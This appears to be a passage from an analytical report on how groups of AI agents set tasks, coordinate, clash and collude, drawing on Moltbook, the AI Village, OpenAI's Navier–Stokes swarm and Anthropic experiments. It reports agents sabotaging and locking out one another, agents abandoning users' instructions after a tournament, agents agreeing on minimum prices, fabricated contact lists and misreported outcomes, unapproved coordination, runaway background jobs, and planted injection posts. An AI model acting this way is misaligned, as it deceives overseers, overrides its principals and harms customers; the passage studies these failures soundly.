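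Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tries to tell them apart by timing. Li, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, reasoned that an agent following its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts an agent at irregular ones. For each account, the method takes the time between successive posts and calculates the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ average interval

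An account that posts at intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours has a coefficient of variation of about 0.1. An account that posts at intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 17 hours has a coefficient of about 1.4. Li counted values below 0.5 as autonomous and values above 1 as human-influenced.

The data covered 226,938 posts from the site's first fourteen days. Only 9,838 accounts had made the five posts that the method requires, and they divided as follows:

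| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

None of the six themes that attracted the most attention began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency started with accounts that posted irregularly. A fourth theme, agents talking about "my human", came from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

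The percentages are less certain than they look in the table. An agent's heartbeat is regular, but the agent doesn't have to post every time. If it posts on a random fraction q of its visits, its coefficient approaches √(1 − q), which is below 0.5 only if q is more than three-quarters. An agent that posts on half of its visits would have a coefficient of about 0.71, and Li would count it as unclear. An outage could also make an otherwise regular agent look human-influenced, since an account with ten intervals of 4 hours and one of 44 hours has a coefficient of about 1.5. The opposite error is possible too, because a person can schedule prompts at regular times.

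A security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours by Li's account, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Afterwards, every owner had to reconnect their agent by hand. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li treats this as the main evidence for the method, since people who were actively prompting their agents would notice the outage first. But Li contradicts this explanation elsewhere in the paper by attributing a rise in regular posting between 3 and 6 February to autonomous agents that needed no reconnecting and came back before the humans did.

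The results also changed a lot between two versions of Li's paper dated five days apart. The earlier version, which used a shorter period and a lower minimum number of posts, classed 26.5% of accounts as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, irregular accounts were also more likely to have promotional posts and owners with no followers, which supported the method, but those links disappeared in the larger data set. It is safer to conclude that people were behind much of Moltbook's most famous content than to rely on any exact share.

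Security researchers at Wiz also found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, and that an unsecured database let people post as any agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of Li's data, almost all on a single day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of one another.

The posts rarely led to sustained exchanges, whoever wrote them. About 94% of comments replied to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human social networks. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that agents hardly adapted to feedback or to one another, and that no agent or idea had a lasting influence on the group.

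Moltbook is therefore weak evidence about agents setting tasks for one another. Li mostly describes conversation and promotion. The closest thing to a request that Li counted was asking for advice on a tricky problem, which appeared in 1,720 posts (0.76% of the total), and the site's instructions had suggested that too. Putting many agents on a shared board does not by itself get them to work together.

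### The Navier–Stokes swarm

In September 2026, a much more productive group of agents worked on a problem that people had chosen. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether speeds in a smooth three-dimensional flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how around 10,000 agents proved that they can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

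The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and exchange messages with others in their group. They found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models write in. If the same 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270 on average, or roughly three an hour. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

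The cost limits who could repeat this work. The agents wrote about 300 billion tokens across all the problems OpenAI tried. The software developer Simon Willison calculates that this much output would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI used a different, internal model whose costs are unknown. At the same price, the Navier–Stokes part would cost about $6.5 million.

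In *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, uses the case to argue that agents can organise themselves. He had expected people to design teams of agents carefully, much as they would build a company. Instead, he writes, OpenAI set the goals, used a few groups of agents and made "one change of direction", while a coding tool called Codex passed the best ideas between groups. The agents within each group decided how to work together.

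OpenAI's own account shows that people were somewhat more involved than this suggests:

- They chose the problems, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems.
- They told some groups to prove that fluid motion always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down.
- They also set easier problems. About 100 agents solved one of these, on the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours.
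- After that success, they moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. This was the change of direction.
- They switched the agents to a newer version of the model partway through.
- They encouraged groups to try different approaches, and used Codex to collect the most useful ideas and share them.

These decisions probably mattered a great deal. A group that never received the Euler result, or that worked only on proving smoothness, might have spent its 88 hours on an approach that failed. But a handful of decisions by people can't account for the contents of 2.7 million messages. Nobody at OpenAI knew what steps the proof would need, so the agents must have come up with many smaller problems themselves. OpenAI hasn't said how many of the messages were requests to another agent, so it is unclear whether the agents mostly set one another tasks or mostly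 shared results.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested organised joint work that nobody had approved. They formed teams and communicated in ways that Mollick says "were never planned".

### Forty-five agents searching for software flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a rare comparison between agents that chose where to work and agents that were assigned places. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they all shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. The agents in the comparison group searched assigned sections of the projects' core code and had no contact with one another.

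| | Shared forum, free choice | Independent, assigned sections |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

Both groups used the same model, Claude Mythos Preview. The 45 agents found almost thirteen times as many flaws as the independent agents, but they used about four times as many tokens and searched more code. Roughly half of their findings came from outside the core code, where the independent agents were not supposed to look. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw when it counts only flaws in the core code.

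Free choice therefore helped mainly by letting the agents search where flaws were easier to find. Anthropic reports that they also built tools for themselves and began to specialise. The forum probably helped with this, but the experiment can't separate the effects of the forum and free choice, because the independent agents had neither. It is also unclear how the independent agents would have done with four times the tokens and permission to search everything.

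Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the independent agents found 9 that the larger group missed. The number of flaws found also depended on the model. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 with the shared forum found 41.

Anthropic gave the agents the goal of finding flaws, a list of projects, the machines and a rule that they should review one another's findings. The agents chose where to search and what to specialise in.

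### Task generation or delegation?

The test for a vague request also works for whole groups of agents. The test is whether someone who had only the instructions people gave could have written the list of tasks.

| Case | What people asked for | Could a person have listed the tasks from that? | Did agents set tasks for one another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village, free weeks | Choose a goal | No | Sometimes, most clearly in the event log |
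| TerraLingua, standard version | Almost nothing | No | Yes, through messages and artifacts |
| Moltbook | Visit regularly, with some suggested topics | Partly, since the site suggested some posts | Rarely |
| Navier–Stokes swarm | Prove or disprove a statement | Only in broad outline | Unclear from the published account |
| Search for software flaws | Find flaws in 15 projects and review one another's findings | The type of task, but not the places to look | Mostly reviews, which people had required |

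The clearest examples of task generation come from TerraLingua and the AI Village's free weeks. In the Village's event log, one agent started a project, others took on parts of it, and their results revealed errors that became new tasks. The TerraLingua example is simpler. An agent offered energy in exchange for information about food, though nobody had told it to recruit help.

The Navier–Stokes swarm lies between delegation and task generation. The project as a whole was delegated, since OpenAI asked for a proof and received one. But the agents must have generated many of the individual tasks themselves, because nobody could have asked for a particular intermediate result before the agents found that the proof needed it. The search for flaws is closer to delegation, because all its tasks were of a kind that people had specified.

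So far, the groups with the most freedom have produced the least that outsiders would want. TerraLingua's artifacts are of no use outside its grid, and many of the Village's self-chosen projects were about the Village. People had chosen the goals of the groups that produced the proof and found the 266 flaws. Freedom also doesn't guarantee variety. When Anthropic asked another group of agents to each build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program.

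This pattern may be due as much to how the experiments were set up as to the agents themselves. OpenAI's agents used a far stronger model and far more computing power than the Village's, and a computer could check their answer. Nobody has yet published a test in which a group with comparable resources chose its own goals. The published accounts also give no follow-up rates, so they cannot show whether the work would have continued after people stopped supplying goals, computing time or new agents.

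## How agents with a shared goal fail to coordinate

Agents can all want the same thing and still get in one another's way. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of groups of agents into three kinds:

- Miscoordination: agents that want the same outcome fail to bring it about.
- Conflict: agents with different goals harm one another's work.
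- Collusion: agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example by agreeing to keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues count a failure as miscoordination only when the agents want the same outcome. Two agents building one program for one owner meet this test because they succeed or fail together. Two agents that both want to win the same contract have similar goals but want different outcomes, so a clash between them counts as conflict. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to arise most often when a single person or company puts several agents on one job.

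Agents with a shared goal can fail to coordinate when they have learned different conventions. Researchers demonstrated this by simulating drivers who had to clear a path for emergency vehicles. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right, following American rules, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian ones. Either rule works if everybody follows it, but together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Each model did what it had learned, so testing each one separately would probably have found nothing wrong.

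Agents with a shared goal can coordinate easily if they can talk. One announces what it will do and the others follow, since none of them gains by lying or refusing. When there is no time to talk, as on a road, they need a convention that they all know in advance.

### Duplicated and clashing work

Agents that write software together usually have time to talk, but they have far more to agree on. In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy browser game. Each group had twelve hours, a forum and a shared store of code. To change the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when somebody merges it into the main version. If two agents rewrite the same lines, their changes conflict, and one agent has to redo its work.

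The older models merged few of their pull requests. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but many conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Groups running on Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because the typical agent kept to files it had written almost entirely itself. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their work.

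All the games were bad. They ran at speeds unsuited to people and had baffling controls. The results were similar whether Anthropic let the agents form their own teams, gave them set roles, or appointed one as chief executive. Anthropic partly blames the models' poor taste in games, which would also affect an agent working alone, so the merge figures are better evidence about coordination than the games are.

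Copies of one model also tend to have the same idea at the same time, probably more often than human programmers would. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents started separate lines of work under the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

The same habit can overload a shared resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and gave them no way to consult one another. The agents wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests and got 117 jobs accepted, or about 20,000 requests per job. This is partly a case of conflict, because each agent was trying to get its own jobs through.

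Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can settle on common practices, but adds that the forum's success depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. The game builders had a forum, and the older models still failed. The AI Village's agents used a simpler method to avoid clashes in their event log, claiming entries in advance. That works well for a list with numbered entries but is harder for a game, where a change to the combat rules can break the shop.

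### Runaway elaboration

Agents that avoid clashes can still overload a project with additions. In August 2025, the AI Village's organisers told the agents that they would soon be able to ask people to do things in the physical world, and invited ideas. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 proposed an artwork visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. The agents then praised one another's suggestions and added more. Within five minutes the plan, which they called the Global Data Mosaic, included time capsules buried around the world, a story passed between continents, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure, and an opening that followed the sun across 24 time zones.

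The Village's own log, AI Digest's *Holiday*, credits o3 with the scavenger hunt and describes a simple photo challenge as the stage before the Mosaic. A Claude model wrote that summary, so neither version of the early steps is certain. According to the log, the agents then spent two days designing dashboards, writing scripts to process the data, documenting everything and setting a launch date, but couldn't share a working link to the form people needed to submit data. A person eventually found the right link, but most of the agents then discovered that they couldn't type in the form in their browser.

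Each addition made sense given the one before, and no agent had the job of removing any. A worldwide hunt needs locations, locations need records, and records seem to need a dashboard. An agent can suggest a dashboard in seconds, but the whole group then has to build and use it.

Rules can grow in the same way. Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford University, had a group of agents write a constitution to guide them in recommending policies. Kozobarich reports that it grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and that the agents spent more time debating procedure than making policy, despite having incentives to make policy. They warned one another about getting bogged down in process but kept doing it. Her account doesn't give the number of agents or name the models, so it is more an illustration than a measurement.

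In the Village, an outsider solved the problem by simplifying the task. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* describes how agents given that goal in spring 2025 spent weeks contacting libraries, recreation centres and a venue that cost at least $7,500. An organiser finally told them to stop and choose a public park. They did, and about 25 people came.

Agents could try to compare every addition with the original goal themselves. Newer models still seem to need reminding, since AI Digest's summary of the Village's work in the week of 29 June 2026 mentions "sprawling documentation empires".

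### Tasks with no end

A stopping rule is a condition under which an agent ends a task. People often leave it out because it seems obvious. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own virtual machines. The results are in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026). One test was whether somebody other than the owner could trap two agents, called Ash and Flux, in an endless loop. It took four attempts:

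1. The researcher asked Ash to keep checking for changed files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes and stopped.
2. The researcher asked Ash to write the time of each check into a file while watching that same file. Ash started two background programs that would run forever and reported that the setup was complete.
3. The researcher asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, and published its source code to compare the two. It sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.
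4. The researcher told both agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. They kept this up for about an hour, then switched off the scheduled jobs behind it.

The fourth attempt comes closest to agents keeping one another busy. During that hour, Ash and Flux designed an unrequested protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up another job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely. But the attempt is weak evidence that such exchanges continue without end, because the researcher's instruction had guaranteed that every message would lead to another, and the agents still stopped by themselves.

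The background programs are more worrying because they can run unnoticed and without further decisions from any agent. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted wasted resources and programs that would be hard to shut down. Ash then left the two existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

Ash stopped promptly in the first attempt, where the instruction included a stopping rule. The owners also found that an agent needed a clear limit when handling ordinary email. They had told it to check its inbox and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same messages repeatedly. They eventually fixed this by limiting it to unread messages. The mailbox's read status then showed which messages were finished, so the agent didn't need its own record.

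Agents can also stop too early. Kozobarich describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5, after several sessions with technical faults, promised to make progress and then quit 80 minutes before the end. When one Village agent announced that it was finishing for the day, others tended to do the same. The organisers added automatic reminders for idle agents, which helped, but such reminders could also keep an agent working on a pointless task. A good stopping rule therefore has to describe the finished result, and an expiry date is useful in case the agents never reach it.

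### False agreement

A group can also settle on the wrong answer even when its members together hold enough information to find the right one. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates, and every fact counts equally. All four know the same three facts in favour of Alice, but each knows a different one of the four facts in favour of Ben. They all start out preferring Alice, three facts to one. If they pooled what they knew, they would prefer Ben, four facts to three.

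Anthropic tested groups of four agents on problems of this type, including hiring, investment and property decisions. The agents discussed the options and then voted, with 400 discussions per model. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. Choosing at random between the two options would have been right 50% of the time. The other models' groups did worse than that because the facts known to every agent favored the worse option. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

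Psychologists have found the same weakness in groups of people, who mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Either nobody mentions the decisive fact, or somebody mentions it and then drops it because the others seem to agree with each other.

In the AI Village, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while the agents were planning their story event. The others recorded the list in their memory files, and from then on every agent had a note confirming that it existed. They spent hours searching their online storage for it. AI Digest's log reports that o3 also supplied digital fingerprints, codes computed from a file's contents, for files that weren't there. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* attributes the episode to "sycophantic agreement" and reports that it took up more than eight hours of every agent's time.

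Viewers told the agents that the list had never existed. An organiser later told them that their memory of lost sign-ups was also false, and that one of them had probably imagined it and the rest had written it down. Kozobarich, apparently describing the same episode, reports that the agents thought people were gaslighting them. They reasoned that the list must be real because their own records mentioned a search for it. Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village in which it praised them for trusting their shared experience over "official pronouncements".

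Two days before the event, the agents believed nobody had signed up. Claude Opus 4 then opened the actual form and found eight replies.

An agent can repeat a false claim even when it has evidence against it. In another project, the charity Heifer International turned down a web tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the group that the charity had declined the tool but "validated" it. Claude Opus 4.1 had received a separate rejection and noted it correctly. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* shows that Opus's memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Opus later claimed in emails that Heifer was using the tool around the world.

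Making agents more suspicious would not solve the problem. In November 2025, according to *The Best Lack All Conviction*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that a reader's comment on its blog didn't appear to exist, when the comment was real but on Claude Opus 4.5's blog. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on four sources, one of which sometimes lied, and those agents trusted too much. Telling agents to trust each other more would help with the divided evidence but do harm with the liar, and telling them to trust each other less would do the reverse.

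Anthropic points out that people handle this with institutions such as reputations, courts and peer review, which agents mostly lack. Some simpler habits might also help. Agents could each list their facts before any of them states a preference. They could also record each claim with its source, so that five notes about a contact list could all be traced back to o3 and counted as one.

### The taxonomy of 2025

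Researchers had begun to catalogue such failures before most of these cases occurred. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, examined records of groups of agents at work on assigned tasks, and built their categories from what they found in 150 of them. To check that the categories were clear, three people labelled 15 records independently. Their agreement scored 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then had a language model help to label more than 1,600 records from seven popular systems. They distinguished 14 types of failure in three categories:

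- System design: the task or the agents' roles are unclear, or an agent ignores them.
- Misalignment between agents: they withhold information, ignore one another or drift off the task.
- Verification: they stop too early, or approve a wrong result.

*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4* (Meiklejohn, 2026) reports that the systems failed on between 41% and 87% of tasks, and that checking the result against the overall objective improved performance by 15.6%. The models are long out of date, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest. The check is still a good idea because it addresses a mistake that also ruined the Global Data Mosaic, where the agents attended to each part and lost sight of the purpose.

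*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) later applied the categories to a new set of runs. Agents ignored the task's instructions in 11.8% of cases and wrongly approved a result in 9.1%, but withheld information in only 0.8%. Verification failures were a strong sign that the whole task would fail. Withholding information was rare in these runs but very damaging in Anthropic's test, so the mix of failures must depend heavily on how people set up the group.

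*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the related criticism that engineers can't use the taxonomy to predict which of the 14 failures a given design will have. Failures are also difficult to diagnose afterwards. In the tests in *MAESTRO* (2026), failed runs often finished without an error message, and different language models disagreed about what had gone wrong. Meiklejohn reports that the original study's automatic labelling was 94% accurate when compared with human experts, but that accuracy may not hold for other systems.

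Often the best remedy is to use fewer agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 comparison in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a group, at much lower cost. Tekofsky reports that when AI Digest gave a Village goal to one agent, that agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village.

### When nobody outside asked for the work

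Cemri and colleagues studied tasks that came from people. People who request work catch many coordination failures without trying. A customer who orders tests for a piece of software knows what they are for, objects to paying for the same tests twice, and stops wanting more tests once the software works. In the AI Village, people told the agents to stop looking for venues, denied that the contact list existed, and found the link to the form. When agents set their own tasks, there may be nobody to catch these failures.

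Suppose the testing agent finds two more faults in the date-reading library. The maintenance agent repairs them and requests a review of the repairs. The review recommends a guide to incomplete dates, and the guide contains examples that need tests. If the library's last user switched to another library in June, both agents could still go on completing every task correctly for months, because each task's verifier checks only whether the task was done, not whether anybody still wants the result.

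Poor coordination can also create work when agents set the tasks. Duplicated effort on a fixed list set by people takes up time but doesn't add tasks to the list. But if two agents repair the same fault in conflicting ways, reconciling the repairs becomes a third task, and if an agent invents a document, searching for it becomes another. The follow-up rate may therefore rise because the agents are coordinating badly.

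Owners could partly make up for the missing requester by requiring agents to name, for every self-set task, a person or customer who will use the result, and by letting the task lapse if that person doesn't confirm it. Checking tasks against the overall objective helps less here than it did for Cemri and colleagues, because a standing instruction such as "keep the library reliable" rules out almost no tasks.

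In early 2026, agents' lack of initiative limited the problem. Shapira and colleagues were surprised that their agents hardly ever used timers or to-do lists to give themselves further work, and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions even when told to act independently. An owner who is asked a question every few steps is still the one requesting the work, but more independent agents would ask less often.

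### Will better models fix this?

Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect that miscoordination will become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable systems could make worse.

The AI Village offers some support. Tekofsky found that agents improved a great deal during 2025. The early ones made up contact lists, abandoned goals to work on spreadsheets and gave up in despair, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had not shown those faults by the end of the year. But an agent could make most of these errors by itself. The invented contact list became a group error when it spread to every memory file, because that required several agents, each behaving fairly sensibly in accepting another's claim.

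Anthropic's test with divided evidence separates individual errors from group errors. Models that were nearly always right alone were wrong in most of their group discussions, so almost all of their failures were group errors. For most models, working in a group lowered accuracy by about 64 to 83 percentage points. The drop was much smaller for Mythos 5, a stronger model, but was still about 15 points.

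Making agents more capable is less likely to help with errors that occur because the agents are alike. Thirty copies of a very capable model may still all choose the same name for their work, since they start with the same instructions and habits. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, list this as "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models all fail on the same input. They treat agents' tendency to reinforce one another's mistakes as a separate danger, and warn that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe together. These risks apply even when one organisation controls every agent.

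Cemri and colleagues also expected that better models would not be enough and that groups of agents, like groups of people, would need good organisation. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) takes up their argument and proposes redundancy and consensus, where several agents do the same work and the system relies on what they agree on. As with R-Zero's majority votes, this won't remove a mistake that all the agents share, and it could make matters worse if they see one another's answers before giving their own.

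The OpenAI agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem are the best evidence for optimism, because they show that thousands of agents can make group errors and still succeed. However, they had one clear question, people to redirect them, and a result that a computer could check. Agents that choose their own work often have none of these. Better models will probably eliminate imaginary contact lists well before they eliminate projects that nobody needs.

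## How agents with different goals come into conflict or collude

Requiring a customer for every self-set task would stop agents from doing work that nobody wants, but not work that others have good reason to oppose. When agents have different owners, a task can benefit the proposer's owner but harm the solver, a third agent or the public.

Suppose the maintenance agent asks the testing agent to run the date library on every day of the last four centuries, under 500 different settings. This is a sensible way to find bugs and costs the first company nothing, but the second company pays for the computing, and its customers may have to wait while the tests run. Suppose also that the repaired library passes every test, but when given 29 February without a year, it now fills in the most recent leap year instead of crashing. A third company's invoicing agent used to catch the crash and ask the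 customer for the missing year. Because of the repair, it now sends invoices with the wrong year.

Tasks that are harmless individually can harm the public when many agents carry them out at once. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, describes a market where many people's shopping agents look for the cheapest insurance or electricity. One seller cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, so they all leave for the next-cheapest seller, which then does the same. In simulations the Gradient Institute cites, agents sharing a renewable resource such as a fishery usually exhausted it quickly, although they could have harvested it sustainably.

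Some requests are designed to do harm. Over 72 hours, two researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook for other agents to follow, including 60 copies of one post. People may have written many of these, but an agent that obeys one still takes on a task against its owner's interests.

### Three copies of a model with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested conflict directly in the August 2026 study that included the fantasy games. Three agents running on the same model were each told to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. Each had its own virtual machine, and the program was on a fourth. At first, none knew about the others. Anthropic watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

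Each instruction was ordinary, but at most one could succeed. A programmer who found a colleague's half-finished rewrite in the wrong language would probably ask what was going on. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and every model tested began to sabotage the others' work while protecting its own. Anthropic sorted the endings into four types:

- Force: one agent shuts the others out.
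- Passivity: all but one of the agents give up.
- Truce: all the agents agree to stand down or to settle the matter in some other way.
- No settlement.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Anthropic says this happened because the older models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

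The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended, not how the agents behaved along the way. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out but later undid the lockout, and the run ended in a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

In many of the truces, the agents explained their instructions to one another, removed the harmful code, apologised and asked a person to step in. This is probably what their users would have wanted, since only people could decide which instructions to cancel. But in several runs, the Mythos 5 agents instead held a tournament, comparing how well the program performed in each language and giving control of it to the winner. The Rust agent looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught "metric shopping". The losing agents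 conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

A user might have asked for the language Go because the whole team knows it, a reason that a speed test doesn't measure. The agents had no authority to give up that request, so the tournament was not a success just because it ended their conflict.

The agents were copies of one model, and they started fighting even though they had neither different values nor a hostile owner. Similarity didn't help the agents in another of Anthropic's tests either. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. The agents could talk to one another, yet they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

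### High prices without an agreement

Conflict between agents usually hurts their owners, so the owners have a reason to stop it. Collusion on prices, however, makes the owners richer at their customers' expense.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in a Bertrand pricing game, in which sellers compete by setting prices. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, one wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents used the public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

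Sellers can reach high prices by learning how their rivals react. Suppose two shops each buy an item for $10 and sell it for $12. Ten customers arrive every hour and buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal, so each shop makes a profit of $10 an hour.

1. The first shop raises its price to $13. It loses its customers for the moment, but it can go back to $12 within minutes if the rise fails.
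2. The second shop sees the new price. If it stays at $12, the first shop will soon return and both will earn $10 an hour again. If it also charges $13, both will earn $15.
3. The second shop matches the rise. Both shops have now seen that a rise can pay.
4. One of them later tries $12.50. The other matches the cut within a minute, so the first gains almost nothing, and both now earn $12.50 an hour instead of $15.
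5. Both shops have now seen that a cut doesn't pay. They go back to $13, and one of them tries $14.

Prices keep rising until too many customers stop buying. Neither shop has sent a message, made a promise or received an instruction to keep prices high.

Speed matters in the fourth step because constant monitoring between agents removes the incentive to undercut. If the shops were open for ten hours and checked prices only once a day, the one that cut its price to $12.50 would serve every customer until closing time. It would earn $25 an hour instead of $15, or $100 more that day.

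Matching prices can result from collusion or from strong competition between identical sellers. Strong competition would keep those prices close to the wholesale price, so an investigator has to look at how far prices stay above cost. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers after the sellers adopted pricing software. That software had no explicit way to communicate, and it did not use language models.

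### Where the money stopped in a town of 100 agents

Agents can also leave people worse off without fighting or colluding, because no agent has the task of passing a benefit on. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of the lakeside district of Pokhara in Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 agents. The agents worked shifts and bought food, and some owned businesses and could set prices and wages. The researchers tracked every rupee.

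They compared worlds with few tourists and worlds with twelve times as many, over two simulated weeks:

| | Few tourists | Many tourists | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 times |
| Businesses with any sales | 304 | 458 | 1.50 times |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 times |
| Wages (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 times |

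The difference in wages was small enough to be due to chance. Wages fell from 90% of revenue to 20%, and the owners kept the gains. Customers didn't pay more either, because owners changed only about 0.3% of menu prices.

Agents also kept most of the money given directly to them. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. About 13 simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7% of it. They had spent 3–4% of the windfall, whereas human households typically spend 20–50%.

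The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from short runs. After two weeks, the ranking of agents from richest to poorest had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.964 between the first and last rankings, where 1 would mean no change. The correlation fell to 0.832 after 12 weeks and 0.752 after 26, so the economy was changing slowly. But there were only four 12-week runs and one 26-week run, all with the ordinary number of tourists, so they can't show whether wages would eventually have caught up after a surge in tourists.

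The town's design also explains some of the result. Menu prices were sticky from the start, and agents used the price-setting tool only about 18 times in some 28,000 actions. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners that they could raise wages would change the result. Replacing the language model changed every outcome they measured (median wealth, for example, fell 23%), so the figures are specific to the models and town they studied. Outside the simulation, an owner's agent could still plausibly fail to consider wages, since few businesses would think to mention them in its instructions.

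### Buying and selling through agents

In the town, prices hardly moved. Two other experiments studied agents that had to find a seller or negotiate a deal.

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which some agents shopped for customers and others represented restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. They measured a customer's benefit from each purchase as

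benefit = value × fit − price,

where fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set the value at twice the average price of the items the customer wanted. If those items cost $10 on average, a customer who gets exactly the right meal for $9 gains $11. If the restaurant lacks the outdoor seating the customer asked for, the customer loses $9.

When the researchers gave each shopping agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible total benefit. All the models did worse when the agents had to write their own ordinary searches. Longer lists of results made their choices even worse, and going from 3 results to 100 lowered the total benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

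One likely reason is that all the models tended to accept the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A restaurant in such a market would gain more by answering instantly than by improving its food, and its agent could discover this without intending to exploit anyone. The models are more than a year old, so newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

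In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their real belongings in December 2025, with a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes, and after that nobody could intervene. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that left a participant with a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Participants were broadly satisfied.

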